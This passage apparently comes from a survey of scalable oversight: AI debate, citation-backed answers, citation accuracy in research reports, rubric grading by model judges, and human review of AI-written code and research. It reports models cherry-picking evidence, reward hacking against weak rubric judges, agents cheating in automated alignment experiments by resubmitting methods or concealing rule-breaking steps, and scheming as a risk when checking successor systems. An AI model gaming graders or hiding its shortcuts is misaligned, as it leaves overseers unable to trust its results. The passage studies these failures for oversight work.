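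Judges' prior opinions are another difference. Hardly anyone has a view on an obscure science fiction story, and in 91% of the debates in Michael and colleagues' study, the judge's initial confidence was within five percentage points of 50%. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* tested debate on people recruited for their mainstream or sceptical beliefs about COVID-19 and climate change. Someone judging a summary of a new novel is more like the judges in the short story debates, so the favourable results concern the case where the main difficulty is the time it takes to read the text.

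### Flaws that neither side can find

In the dispute about prime numbers, Bob has to know which half of the range Alice has miscounted. He can count the primes up to a million himself, but not the primes up to a number with hundreds of digits. The original proposal assumed that an honest debater could do this kind of work however long it took. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest side needs only a manageable number of steps, even against an opponent who can use exponentially many.

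A dishonest debater can also use an obfuscated argument, which splits a false claim into many smaller ones. Only one of these is false, and neither debater can feasibly work out which. The honest debater may be sure that the conclusion is wrong but can't point to the mistake. A judge who expects the honest debater to name a specific flaw, as a critique does, will side with the dishonest one.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes a protocol in which the honest side doesn't have to find the flaw. One debater, the prover, splits the claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, states how likely each of them is to be true, and the prover then has to challenge an estimate. Suppose there are 100 smaller claims, all of which must hold, and one is false. The estimator can give each a probability of 99%. If the prover can't locate the flaw either, it can't tell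 which estimates are wrong. Yet 100 independent claims with a 99% chance each would all be true only

$$0.99^{100} \approx 37\%$$

of the time, so the judge learns that the argument is weak without learning where it fails. If the prover hides the flaw again one level down, the estimates there are off by at most 1/q², where q is the number of smaller claims, or one in 10,000 in this example. The guarantee depends on the conclusion not changing with small errors in the estimates, and it is a mathematical result about idealised debaters, so it doesn't show how people would judge such a debate.

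Obfuscation should be rarer in disputes about a plot, because a debater who has read the novel can usually find the relevant chapter. A more ordinary failure is that the honest debater doesn't use evidence that exists. This happened in 46% of the debates that judges got wrong in Michael and colleagues' study. In Khan and colleagues' study, judges most often erred because the debater with the right answer chose poor quotations. Those debaters had stories of a few thousand words to search, and a novel can be twenty times as long.

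## Research reports: rubrics, citations and model judges

An AI system can attach the passages it relied on to its answer, much as debaters quote a story to a judge who hasn't read it. Research tools from OpenAI, Google and others now search the web, read what they find and write long reports full of links. In *DeepResearch Bench* (2025), a test of such tools, reports by Google's Gemini Deep Research averaged 111 effective citations. Following one link takes a minute or two, but hardly anyone will follow a hundred, let alone look for sources the report should have used but didn't.

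### Answers with evidence attached

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 a text-only web browser. The model could search, follow links, scroll and quote passages from the current page, and the software saved each passage with the page's title. After at most 100 actions, the model used the saved passages to write a paragraph-length answer. Most of the questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

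Evaluators then compared pairs of answers, each with its own passages. Without the passages, they would have faced what the researchers call "a difficult and subjective process of independent research". Judging whether a passage supports a claim is easier than judging whether the claim is true. It is also easier to explain clearly in instructions, so evaluators agree more often. The best version of the model wrote 64 answers, and a reward model chose one. Evaluators preferred the chosen answer 56% of the time when comparing it with one that a person had written using the same browser.

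A few months later, *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) made the evidence harder to fake. Its model, GopherCite, gave an answer and a quotation, and the software only let it quote the source word for word. Evaluators marked whether the answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation supported it, meaning that the quotation alone convinced them the whole answer was true. GopherCite's answers passed both tests on 80% of factual questions and 67% of questions that called for an explanation. When it declined to answer the third of questions it was least sure about, the figures rose to 90% and 80%.

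### What a quotation cannot show

Suppose a report states that a drug prevents migraines and quotes a trial that found this. The quotation supports the claim, but the trial may have been badly run, the next paragraph of its paper may limit the result to patients under 30, and four later trials may have found no effect. An evaluator who reads only the quotation can't rule out any of these problems. Missing trials are the hardest to notice, for the same reason that it's hard to notice when a book summary leaves out a chapter.

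WebGPT made mistakes of this kind. When a test question asked whether you will succeed if you dream of doing something and make a wish, it answered that you can make a wish come true by the power of thought. Nakano and colleagues chose this example to show the model's use of unreliable sources. GopherCite had no defence against bad sources either, and Menick and colleagues found that it could pick misleading evidence even from authoritative ones.

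If evaluators reward answers whose cited passages convince them, a model can learn in training to choose convincing passages, whether or not they reflect the evidence fairly. Nakano and colleagues acknowledge that their method encourages this cherry-picking, and they expect more capable models to do it more. They suggest using debate, in which models look for evidence on both sides. They also worry that people will rely too much on answers with citations because the citations make them look more authoritative.

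A grader can judge whether a claim is true separately from whether its citation supports it. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark of research reports, instructs a model judge to give both verdicts on each claim. The judge may use only the cited source to check the citation, but it may use any evidence it has to check the fact. If the cited source doesn't support a claim but another source confirms it, the claim passes and the citation fails.

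### Citation accuracy in recent reports

*ReportBench* (2025) distinguishes citations to real sources that don't support the sentence from citations to sources the model made up. Software can catch many of the invented sources by trying to open the link, but a person or a model has to read a real source to check whether it supports the sentence.

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) ran three checks on reports by 14 models. A program tested whether each link opened. A model judge then decided whether the linked page was about the same topic as the claim, and whether it supported the claim's specific facts. The table shows some of the results.

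| Model | Link opens | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 96% | 77% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98% | 92% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 81% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 94% | 48% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99% | 87% | 39% |

Someone who clicks on a few links and sees relevant pages therefore learns very little about whether the report is accurate. When the researchers let the models search more, by raising the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still opened and stayed on topic.

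These figures are probably somewhat harsh. The judge failed any claim it was uncertain about, and the software applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, which may be more than the citation was meant to cover. Other measurements differ widely. According to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), citation accuracy on DeepResearch Bench ranged from 78% to 94%, while the best system on another benchmark, DRACO, scored only 65% for citation quality. The systems, questions and rules all differed, so no single error rate describes research reports in general.

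A long report can contain many bad citations even when most of its citations are accurate. In *ResearchRubrics*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) cite figures of 111 citations at 81% accuracy for Gemini and 31 at 90% for Perplexity, another research tool. At those rates, the Gemini report has more than twenty bad citations and the Perplexity report has about three.

A report can also mislead by stating its conclusions more firmly than its sources allow, even when every citation is correct. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, call this smoothing. In one example, a report concluded that one method of generating images looked more promising than the approach behind Stable Diffusion, a well-known image generator. One cited paper reported that people preferred the images from its method, but a table in the same paper gave that method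 a lower score than a Stable Diffusion model on an automatic test.

To measure smoothing, the researchers had one model search the cited documents for evidence supporting each conclusion and another search them for evidence that limited or contradicted it. They sorted the evidence by topic, and a judge scored each conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. The researchers consider conclusions that score 3 or more materially misleading, and the table gives the share of such conclusions across four sets of questions.

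| System | Conclusions scoring 3 or more |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25–27% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 23–32% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45–54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46–60% |
| DR Tulu (open source) | 59–69% |
| QUEST (open source) | 55–73% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 85–93% |

The researchers think that models smooth partly because they don't read enough. Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited, but it was also one of the two best systems, so unread pages can't explain most of the differences between systems. The method also searches only the documents that a report cites, so if a model never found the contrary trials, its report gets no penalty for omitting them.

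Having systems check their own claims seems to help. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) tested whether systems can tell how closely existing papers match a research question. When the researchers gave the systems the papers directly, independent checks rejected 26 of the systems' 38 claims that a paper was a near match. The systems' own checks rejected 21 of those 26 and kept 9 of the 12 correct claims. Dropping the claims the systems rejected would lower the share of wrong claims from 68% to 36%.

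### Grading against a rubric

Citation checks start from the claims in a report, so evaluators also need a list of what it should contain, as in the Pyramid method for summaries. A rubric provides this list and can also cover reasoning, style and likely mistakes.

For ResearchRubrics, one person wrote a research question and a set of criteria, a second reviewed them until both were satisfied, and a third made final changes. Each criterion has a weight from −5 to 5. A weight of 4 or 5 marks something that an adequate report can't do without, and a negative weight marks a mistake. A model judge then reads a finished report and decides, for each criterion, whether the report meets it. The score is the sum of the weights of the criteria met, divided by the sum of the positive weights:

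$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i m_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}$$

Here wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and mᵢ is 1 if the report meets it and 0 if not. Suppose a town asks whether to replace its diesel buses with electric ones.

| Criterion | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Compares costs over the whole life of a bus | 5 | Yes |
| Considers how far the buses can travel in winter | 3 | No |
| Describes another town's experience | 2 | Yes |
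| Recommends a bus that is no longer on sale | −4 | Yes |

The report scores (5 + 2 − 4) / (5 + 3 + 2) = 0.3. A report that discussed only winter range and made no mistakes would also score 0.3, but the town would learn quite different things from the two reports, so the separate verdicts are more informative than the total.

As with the Pyramid method, the rubric takes a lot of work to write, so it is worthwhile only if it is reused. It is very useful to a developer who tests every new version of a model on the same questions, but it doesn't help someone who wants a single report, because writing the rubric takes longer than checking the report.

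A rubric also covers only what its writers foresaw. If the report on buses gives a false figure for the price of electricity, and no criterion mentions it, the score stays the same. Some criteria in ResearchRubrics cover whether references support the claims, but under the scoring formula the judge receives only the question, the report and the criterion, not the cited pages. A report that does badly on the citation checks above could therefore still score well on such a rubric.

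### Three rubrics and what they cost

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) tests answers to medical questions. The answers are much shorter than research reports, but experts have checked few other rubrics as extensively. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that OpenAI worked with 262 doctors from 60 countries to build the benchmark's 5,000 conversations, and that GPT-4.1 grades the answers. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* puts the number of criteria at 48,562, or about ten per conversation.

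*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) provides rubrics for grading attempts to repeat the experiments in a machine learning paper from scratch, a task that takes an expert at least several days. Each rubric is a tree. The requirement at the top is that the attempt reproduced the paper's main contributions, and the branches divide this into smaller and smaller requirements, until an expert who knows the paper could check each in under 15 minutes. The judge passes or fails these smallest requirements, and every higher score is a weighted average of the scores below it.

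The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 such requirements, about 416 per paper. Each rubric took several weeks to write, with help from one of the paper's original authors. An expert needed tens of hours to grade one attempt by hand. A judge built on OpenAI's o3-mini graded one for about $66, or 16 cents per requirement.

ResearchRubrics is the closest of the three to ordinary research reports. It has 101 questions on subjects from business planning to history. It took over 2,800 hours of human work, or about 28 hours per question and more than an hour per criterion. The writers had strong scientific or technical backgrounds and chose topics they knew, but weren't specialists in each one.

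| Benchmark | Who worked on the criteria | Number of criteria | Model judge against experts (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | OpenAI and 262 doctors | 48,562 | 0.71 |
| PaperBench | Researchers and the papers' authors | 8,316 | 0.83 |
| ResearchRubrics | People with technical backgrounds | 2,593 | 0.72–0.76 |

The figures for HealthBench and ResearchRubrics are macro F1 scores, which average one F1 score for "met" and one for "not met". A judge that marked every criterion "met" would agree with HealthBench's doctors 77% of the time, but its macro F1 would be only 0.44. PaperBench's score may be higher because its requirements are so specific. PaperBench still describes its judge as less accurate than an expert.

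Experts also disagree with each other. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts from 186 of the doctors. In 22.5% of cases, doctors who judged the same answer on the same criterion reached different verdicts. Depending on the topic, doctors agreed with each other 55% to 75% of the time, and the model judge agreed with doctors at about the same rate.

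Knowing which doctor gave a verdict explained only 2.4% of the variation, so differences in strictness were not the main cause of disagreement. Doctors disagreed in 28% of cases when the conversation lacked information or was ambiguous, and in 13% otherwise. They disagreed no more than usual when the medical evidence itself was uncertain. Clearer questions should therefore reduce some of the disagreement, though Borgohain and Mariathas could not explain most of it.

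### How far to trust a model judge

The case for model judges is partly that they cost less than human experts, as PaperBench shows, and partly that their judgments tend to match the experts'. In *FinResearchBench II* (2026), three financial analysts with about ten years' experience each and three language models applied criteria to reports 4,052 times. A model and an analyst agreed 84.8% of the time, while two analysts agreed 81.1%.

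If every verdict has a right answer and everyone errs independently, these figures mean that each analyst is right about 89% of the time and each model about 94%. But models and analysts would also agree more often if they made the same mistakes, such as passing a confident paragraph that doesn't quite answer the question. Borgohain and Mariathas make a similar point about a medical evaluation in which a panel of models matched clinicians slightly better than clinicians matched one another. They attribute the difference to the models being more consistent, not to better judgement.

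How often experts agree with a model judge depends heavily on how researchers ask them. For *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026), five annotators saw the judge's score and reasoning for each criterion and marked 97.5% of them as reasonable. People who grade without seeing the judge's verdict agree with it far less often, as the figures above show. Annotators can call a verdict reasonable even if they would have given a different one, and a written justification is easy to accept.

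A judge can also apply every criterion correctly and still produce a score that doesn't reflect quality. *DRBench Pro* (2026) checked for this by having three experts rate 72 reports from 1 to 10, without reference to the rubric scores. The benchmark's scores had Spearman rank correlations of 0.78 to 0.83 with the experts' ratings. This is good evidence that the method can separate strong reports from weak ones, although it comes from only 12 questions.

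Choosing between two good systems is harder. *Autorubric* (2026) had two judge models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, grade research tools on the same 931 criteria. The judges agreed on 78.5% of verdicts. They disagreed on 14% to 15% of criteria about listing items or going into depth, but on 28% of those that called for critical analysis. The gap between the top two tools was statistically significant under Claude's grades but not under Gemini's.

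Better instructions narrow such differences. In *DEER* (2025), agreement among five model judges rose from 0.33 to 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, when experts added guidance for each task. It seems that people have to write the guidance. Sharma and colleagues found that short examples in the criteria slightly improved agreement between judges and people. When a language model rewrote the criteria with extra detail, however, macro F1 fell from 0.72–0.76 to 0.51–0.56.

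Onweller and colleagues list three known biases of model judges, which can favour an answer for its position, for its length, or because the same model wrote it. Rubrics reduce position bias because the judge sees one report at a time. The order of the possible verdicts could still matter, so Autorubric shuffled it. Developers can limit a model's bias towards its own answers by using judges from several companies, but this won't remove biases that all the judges share.

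In Sharma and colleagues' tests, longer reports by Gemini and OpenAI tended to score higher, with correlations of about 0.24 to 0.28. A longer report has room to meet more criteria, so part of the difference is deserved. The researchers could not tell how much without an experiment that varied length and kept the information the same.

### Training on rubric scores

In mathematics, a program can compare a model's answer with the correct one and reward a match. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) extends this to questions without a single correct answer by using the rubric score as the reward. It treats the mathematical case as the simplest possible rubric, with one criterion of weight 1. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes later work in which using checkable answers for closed problems and rubrics for open ones did better than using either alone.

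Because the rubric stays fixed while the model learns, the model can over-optimise for it, as happened with Reddit summaries. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separates two ways this can happen. The judge may credit criteria that the answer doesn't meet, or the rubric may leave out something important.

The researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical and science questions. Some runs used GPT-4o-mini as the judge, which is cheap and fairly unreliable, and others used the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, a panel of three leading models from different companies graded the same answers with the same rubrics. The researchers then calculated the share, by weight, of the training judge's newly credited criteria that all three panel models rejected.

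With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. By the end, most of the model's apparent improvement came from learning to get past the judge. Its HealthBench score peaked at 0.293 and then lost a quarter of its gain. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, and the HealthBench score had reached 0.316 and was still rising when training ended.

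The judges' mistakes fell into three groups of similar size: accepting an answer that met only one of a criterion's two requirements, giving credit for a point the answer only hinted at, and accepting a statement that was on the right topic but wasn't the required claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. The two judges weren't necessarily wrong about the same answers, but the similar proportions suggest that a better judge makes the same kinds of mistakes less often, and that a model could learn to exploit those too.

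The training reward kept rising almost to the end of every run, so a developer who watched only the reward would not have known when to stop. Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They showed the model the rubric, had it write answers, and measured how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. This likelihood rises as the model learns the rubric's criteria. It followed the panel's scores closely (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97), and with the weak judge it stopped rising in the middle of training, as the panel's scores did.

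Using a strong judge did not solve the second problem. Leading models that graded with the rubric rated the trained model's answers higher than the answers from before training, but those that judged overall quality without the rubric did the opposite. After training, the answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

The rubrics probably explain much of this. None of their criteria had a negative weight, and most rewarded an answer for including something. An extra paragraph could therefore earn points but would rarely lose any, even if half of it was wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues found that answers with more claims tended to get lower overall ratings, though they describe this only as a correlation. The judges that worked without a rubric were also models and may have their own biases.

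Negative weights are an obvious remedy, but the scoring formula has to handle them sensibly. Mahmoud and colleagues describe a reward that gives credit for avoiding a mistake and divides the total by the sum of the weights' absolute values. With this formula, the report on buses would score 7/14, or 0.5, instead of 0.3. A blank page would score 4/14, or 0.29, because it doesn't recommend the wrong bus.

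Several newer methods change the rubric instead of the judge. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the criteria before training starts. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random part of the rubric at each step, so the model doesn't train on a fixed list. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises the criteria during training in response to the model's errors. One of its targets is "vacuous credit", where a judge passes an answer that gives general safety advice or empty assurances instead of the required content.

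Testing these remedies requires an independent measure of quality. Rubric Dropout compares the training judge's scores with those of a stronger judge from another model family, to find the point where one score keeps rising while the other falls. The test works even if both judges have fixed biases, because adding a constant amount to a score doesn't change whether it rises or falls. But if the model learns something that fools both judges, the two scores will rise together. Only a person who checks the answers against the sources would notice, and the rubric was supposed to make that checking unnecessary.

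## AI-written research and code: when review takes longer than production

AI systems now produce code and research faster than people can check it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) shows how this gap opened at one software company, based on a study of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of accepted pull requests per engineer within a year. Engineers were to do this using AI tools, with no limit on spending.

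The company reached its target in the tenth month. By then about 90% of pull requests carried its label for AI-written work. There were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled.

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21 | 44 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
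| Reviewed with a comment that a person wrote | about 39% | about 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |

People commented on about 1.7 times as many pull requests as before, if the starting percentages apply to the same months as the baseline for volume. But the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

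It is harder to say whether worse code got through. The share of pull requests that the company accepted fell only from 91% to 85%, and the share that undid an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change went in, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix to the same project than a new feature. The researchers take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but claim no more than that. Acceptance means less once review has become lenient or automatic. The share of reversals can fall because the total number of pull requests has grown, and the changes labelled as AI-written may tend to be safer ones. These figures also don't capture faults that nobody has noticed yet or code that will be hard to maintain.

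The review counts have a similar weakness, because a reviewer who spends ten minutes on a change and finds nothing wrong leaves the same record as one who approves it in ten seconds. Some evidence suggests that people took care when they did look. Among changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, AI-written ones drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to acceptance. Late in the study, though, the company began letting AI tools review and approve some changes without a person.

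The difference is smaller in open-source AI projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* covers public code from 224 organisations, where at least 17% of recent pull requests had traces of AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without such traces. For pull requests with traces, the share was typically about eight percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the analysis gave each contributor equal weight, which suggests that a few very prolific contributors account for it.

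### Experts' verdicts on AI-written research

A research paper can have working code and correct statistics and still fail to answer its question, so reviewing it takes more than running the code. Ordinary peer review often doesn't settle whether a paper is good. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, has twice had two committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again.

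Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, cite those experiments as one reason they chose better-informed reviewers. They gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two NeurIPS submissions that were not yet public. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model for tabular data is given unfamiliar data. The agent had six days for each question, along with $3,000 of model use, computing power for experiments and web access. Each submission's original authors, who had spent months on the same question, then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

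They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agent had done all the engineering by itself, including hundreds of experiments. But it tested promising ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped them when they failed, and wrote up the failure as a finding. In the second paper, it tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could. One of the question's original authors called that conclusion "a huge leap".

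The agent could also send its drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the experts raised later. Its own reviewing model never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. The agent responded by adding caveats and narrowing its claims, but it never redesigned the study. The critiques listed serious objections among many minor ones, so they were useful mainly to a reader who could tell which were fatal. Because both papers were poor, the experiment can't show whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one.

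The sample is only two papers, partly because thorough grading takes days and needs an expert on the exact question. A developer can run a hundred agents at once for six days but can't easily find a hundred experts to read the results. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers and had their own answers to compare them with. When the researchers repeated one of the tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw much the same failures, though stronger models have come out since.

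### Choosing where people look

Experts could instead step in at a few points while the work is under way. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (Zhu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested this on 200 AI-run social science projects, using four datasets that ranged from a modern British health study to population registers from Qing-dynasty China. In half of the projects, Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked alone throughout and wrote its own code for the data and statistics. In the other half, fixed programs did the data work and statistics, and a person decided which question to study, whether the method could answer it, and whether to publish. Three experts then judged the results without knowing which setup had produced them.

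Of the projects that ran alone, 72% had a critical failure, compared with 16% of the others. The gap was widest for the Qing registers (88% against 16%), which appear in very few published papers and were probably the least familiar to the model. Invented references and other fabrications were the main problem in 21 of the projects that ran alone and in 3 of the others.

In calculating the 16% failure rate, the researchers counted it as a success when a person refused to approve a project because of a flaw, since the flawed claim went no further. This is a reasonable way to judge a safeguard, but a person who refused everything would have a failure rate of zero. A better measure of the research itself is the share of projects whose method could credibly support a claim about cause and effect. That share rose from 31% to 65%, so about a third of the projects still fell short.

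One project studied how a Chinese rural health insurance scheme affected inflammation by comparing rural people in the scheme with people in cities. The comparison is valid only if the two groups were changing in the same way before the scheme began, and a standard statistical test showed that they weren't. Early drafts reported the test but played down the result. Repeated rounds of AI review gave the problem more weight, and a person refused to approve the study at the last of the three decisions.

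In 80 further runs, Zhu and colleagues switched the human decisions and the fixed programs on and off separately. The table gives the share of projects with a failure.

| | With human decisions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed programs for data and statistics | 20% | 35% |
| Code written by the model | 45% | 70% |

Each figure comes from only 20 projects, so some differences could be due to chance. Still, the fixed programs seem to have helped at least as much as the people. A program that always calculates a statistic the same way leaves a reviewer one less thing to check. The researchers did not record how long people took to decide, so the study doesn't show how much expert time this arrangement would save.

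### When the parts are hard to judge too

These checks relied on experts who could tell a credible method from a poor one. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, considers research in which expert judgement is itself unreliable. Its subject is alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. A leading proposal is to have AI agents do more and more of this research. Each generation of agents would gather evidence that the next, more capable one isn't "scheming" (secretly pursuing its own goal), and people would use that evidence to decide whether to deploy the new generation.

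Researchers can't safely test a new AI system by putting it where it could do serious harm and watching what happens. They have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how well the results apply to the new system. Bowkis and colleagues call this a hard-to-supervise task, one with no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. In most sciences, later work eventually exposes such mistakes, but here people might discover them only after deploying a dangerous system.

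Splitting the judgement into smaller ones, as Wu and colleagues did with books, helps only if people can judge the parts more reliably than the whole. Some parts of a safety assessment are easy to judge, such as whether an experiment's code ran correctly. Others may divide experts as much as the original question does, such as how relevant an experiment on a small, deliberately dishonest model is to a large model that seems honest. People can usually settle a dispute about a novel by checking the text, but the answer here may depend on another matter of opinion. Bowkis and colleagues still think splitting is useful wherever the parts are easier to judge, and they leave open how often that is.

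They also expect errors in AI-written research to be harder to catch than human errors. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model that it is being tested. Agents can also produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry.

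Even if each paper is sound, people can draw the wrong conclusion when they combine several. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new system isn't scheming, but that all rely on the same theory of how such systems behave. A reader who treats them as ten independent pieces of evidence will be far too confident, because if the theory is wrong, all ten may be wrong.

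A calculation with invented numbers shows the size of the effect. Take five findings, each with a 90% chance of being right. If their errors are independent, then

$$P(\text{all right}) = 0.9^5 \approx 59\% \qquad\qquad P(\text{all wrong}) = 0.1^5 = 0.00001$$

Now let all five depend on one test, with a chance s = 5% that the test is flawed in a way that makes every finding wrong. If the test is sound, each finding has a further chance q of being wrong for reasons of its own. Setting q at about 5.3% keeps each finding 90% reliable overall, and the formulas become

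$$P(\text{all right}) = (1-s)(1-q)^5 \qquad\qquad P(\text{all wrong}) = s + (1-s)\,q^5$$

| | Independent errors | Shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Each finding is right | 90% | 90% |
| All five are right | 59% | 72% |
| All five are wrong | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 20 |

The shared flaw helps an argument that needs all five findings, because all five are then more likely to be right at once. It is dangerous when people treat the findings as five separate reasons to trust a system, each sufficient on its own. They would put the chance that all five are wrong at 1 in 100,000, when it is 5,000 times higher. A reviewer who checked the findings one at a time would rate each one 90% likely to be right whether or not they shared a flaw, so someone has to ask what the papers have in common, because reading each one more carefully would not reveal the problem.

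Bowkis and colleagues point out that, besides sharing a theory, papers may come from agents with the same training and be reviewed by people with the same biases. They argue that existing methods of scalable oversight, including debate, don't handle this well because these methods assume that the answers to the parts are straightforward to combine. They warn about what could happen but don't measure how often such errors occur.

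### Research that a test can score

One reply is to give agents research whose results people can measure. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, cite the argument by Bowkis and colleagues and say that their own tasks are comparatively safe to automate because tests chosen in advance can measure whether a fix works. They picked ten known faults of language models, including deception, flattery and complying with requests designed to get around safety rules. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed and tried ways of retraining a small model to remove one fault at a time, then kept improving whichever scored best across three to five tests.

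For all ten faults, the agents' best method also improved the model on another test the agents had never seen. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. For seven of the faults, 28 experienced researchers had up to eight hours to propose a method, and the agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven. Anthropic, the AI company that hosted the project, reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model's deception score and a perfect one, compared with 20% for the human researchers. This comparison favours the agents, because their figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts and the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results.

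The agents tried far more methods than a person could check by rerunning them, so each agent had to write a short paper describing its method before it saw any results. This kept it from changing the explanation afterwards. One AI monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, and another compared the code with the paper. Chen and colleagues found cheating in about 38 of 1,601 agent runs (2.4%) and excluded them. Some agents had resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score, and others had concealed a step that broke the rules. The monitor that checked the code ran on the same model as the agents, so the two could share blind spots, and the 2.4% leaves out any cheating that went undetected.

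Kirgis and colleagues used the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, for the two papers that the experts rejected. The two projects differed in many ways, but the contrast fits the view that agents do much better when they have a score to measure their progress. Wen, Qiu and colleagues had earlier reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that agents outperformed human researchers at training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision, a task closer to scalable oversight.

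People still have to choose the tests. Chen and colleagues checked each test extensively before using it, and when agents trained against a single test, the gains did not carry over to others. People therefore make the hard judgement once, when choosing the tests, instead of for every result, and can reuse it, much as with a rubric. If the tests don't measure honesty, a high score is little evidence of it, however many methods the agents try. Bowkis and colleagues expect this problem to become more serious when agents start designing the tests as well.

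The researchers have also narrowed their claim. An earlier version of the paper was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* and said that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. The later version drops "reliably" from the title, adds "well-characterized", and no longer calls the benchmark objective.

### Proofs that a computer checks

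In mathematics, a computer can do most of the checking. An author using Lean, a proof-checking system, writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof in a formal language. A program then checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, regardless of who wrote the proof, how long it is or how convincing it sounds. Bowkis and colleagues list compelling but false proofs among the errors that current models make, and Lean would reject such a proof at the first invalid step.

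In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an AI model, some with Lean proofs. A referee who needed 20 hours for each would take more than 14,000 hours to read them all. If a manuscript's main theorem has a complete Lean proof, the referee doesn't have to check the argument, and anyone with the files can rerun the Lean check.

The referee does have to read the formal statement of the theorem, because Lean can't tell whether it says what the author meant. The twin prime conjecture, a famous unsolved problem, claims that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. A formal version could read

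$$\forall N \;\; \exists p > N : \; p \text{ and } p+2 \text{ are both prime}$$

The twin prime conjecture says that for every number N, there is a pair of primes greater than N that differ by 2. If the author leaves "> N" out of the formal statement, it requires only one pair, and p = 3 works for every N. Lean would accept a very short proof, and the author could then claim in a manuscript that a computer had verified the conjecture. The proof would contain no mistake, and only someone who compared the formal statement with the conjecture would see what was wrong.

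The definitions that a statement relies on can also contain mistakes, and in advanced mathematics these definitions may be long. The referee should also check that the proof doesn't depend on an extra assumption or an unfinished step, though Lean can list the assumptions a proof uses. All this usually takes far less reading than the proof itself. Mathematicians still have to judge whether the theorem is new or interesting.

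The 722 manuscripts are so recent that mathematicians outside OpenAI have had little time to check whether the formal statements match the claims. Manuscripts without a Lean proof still need a referee to follow the whole argument. Outside mathematics, a formal proof can show that a program meets a written specification, but people have to decide whether the specification describes what users need. No proof can show that an experiment on a small model is relevant to a large one.

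### Accounts linked to evidence

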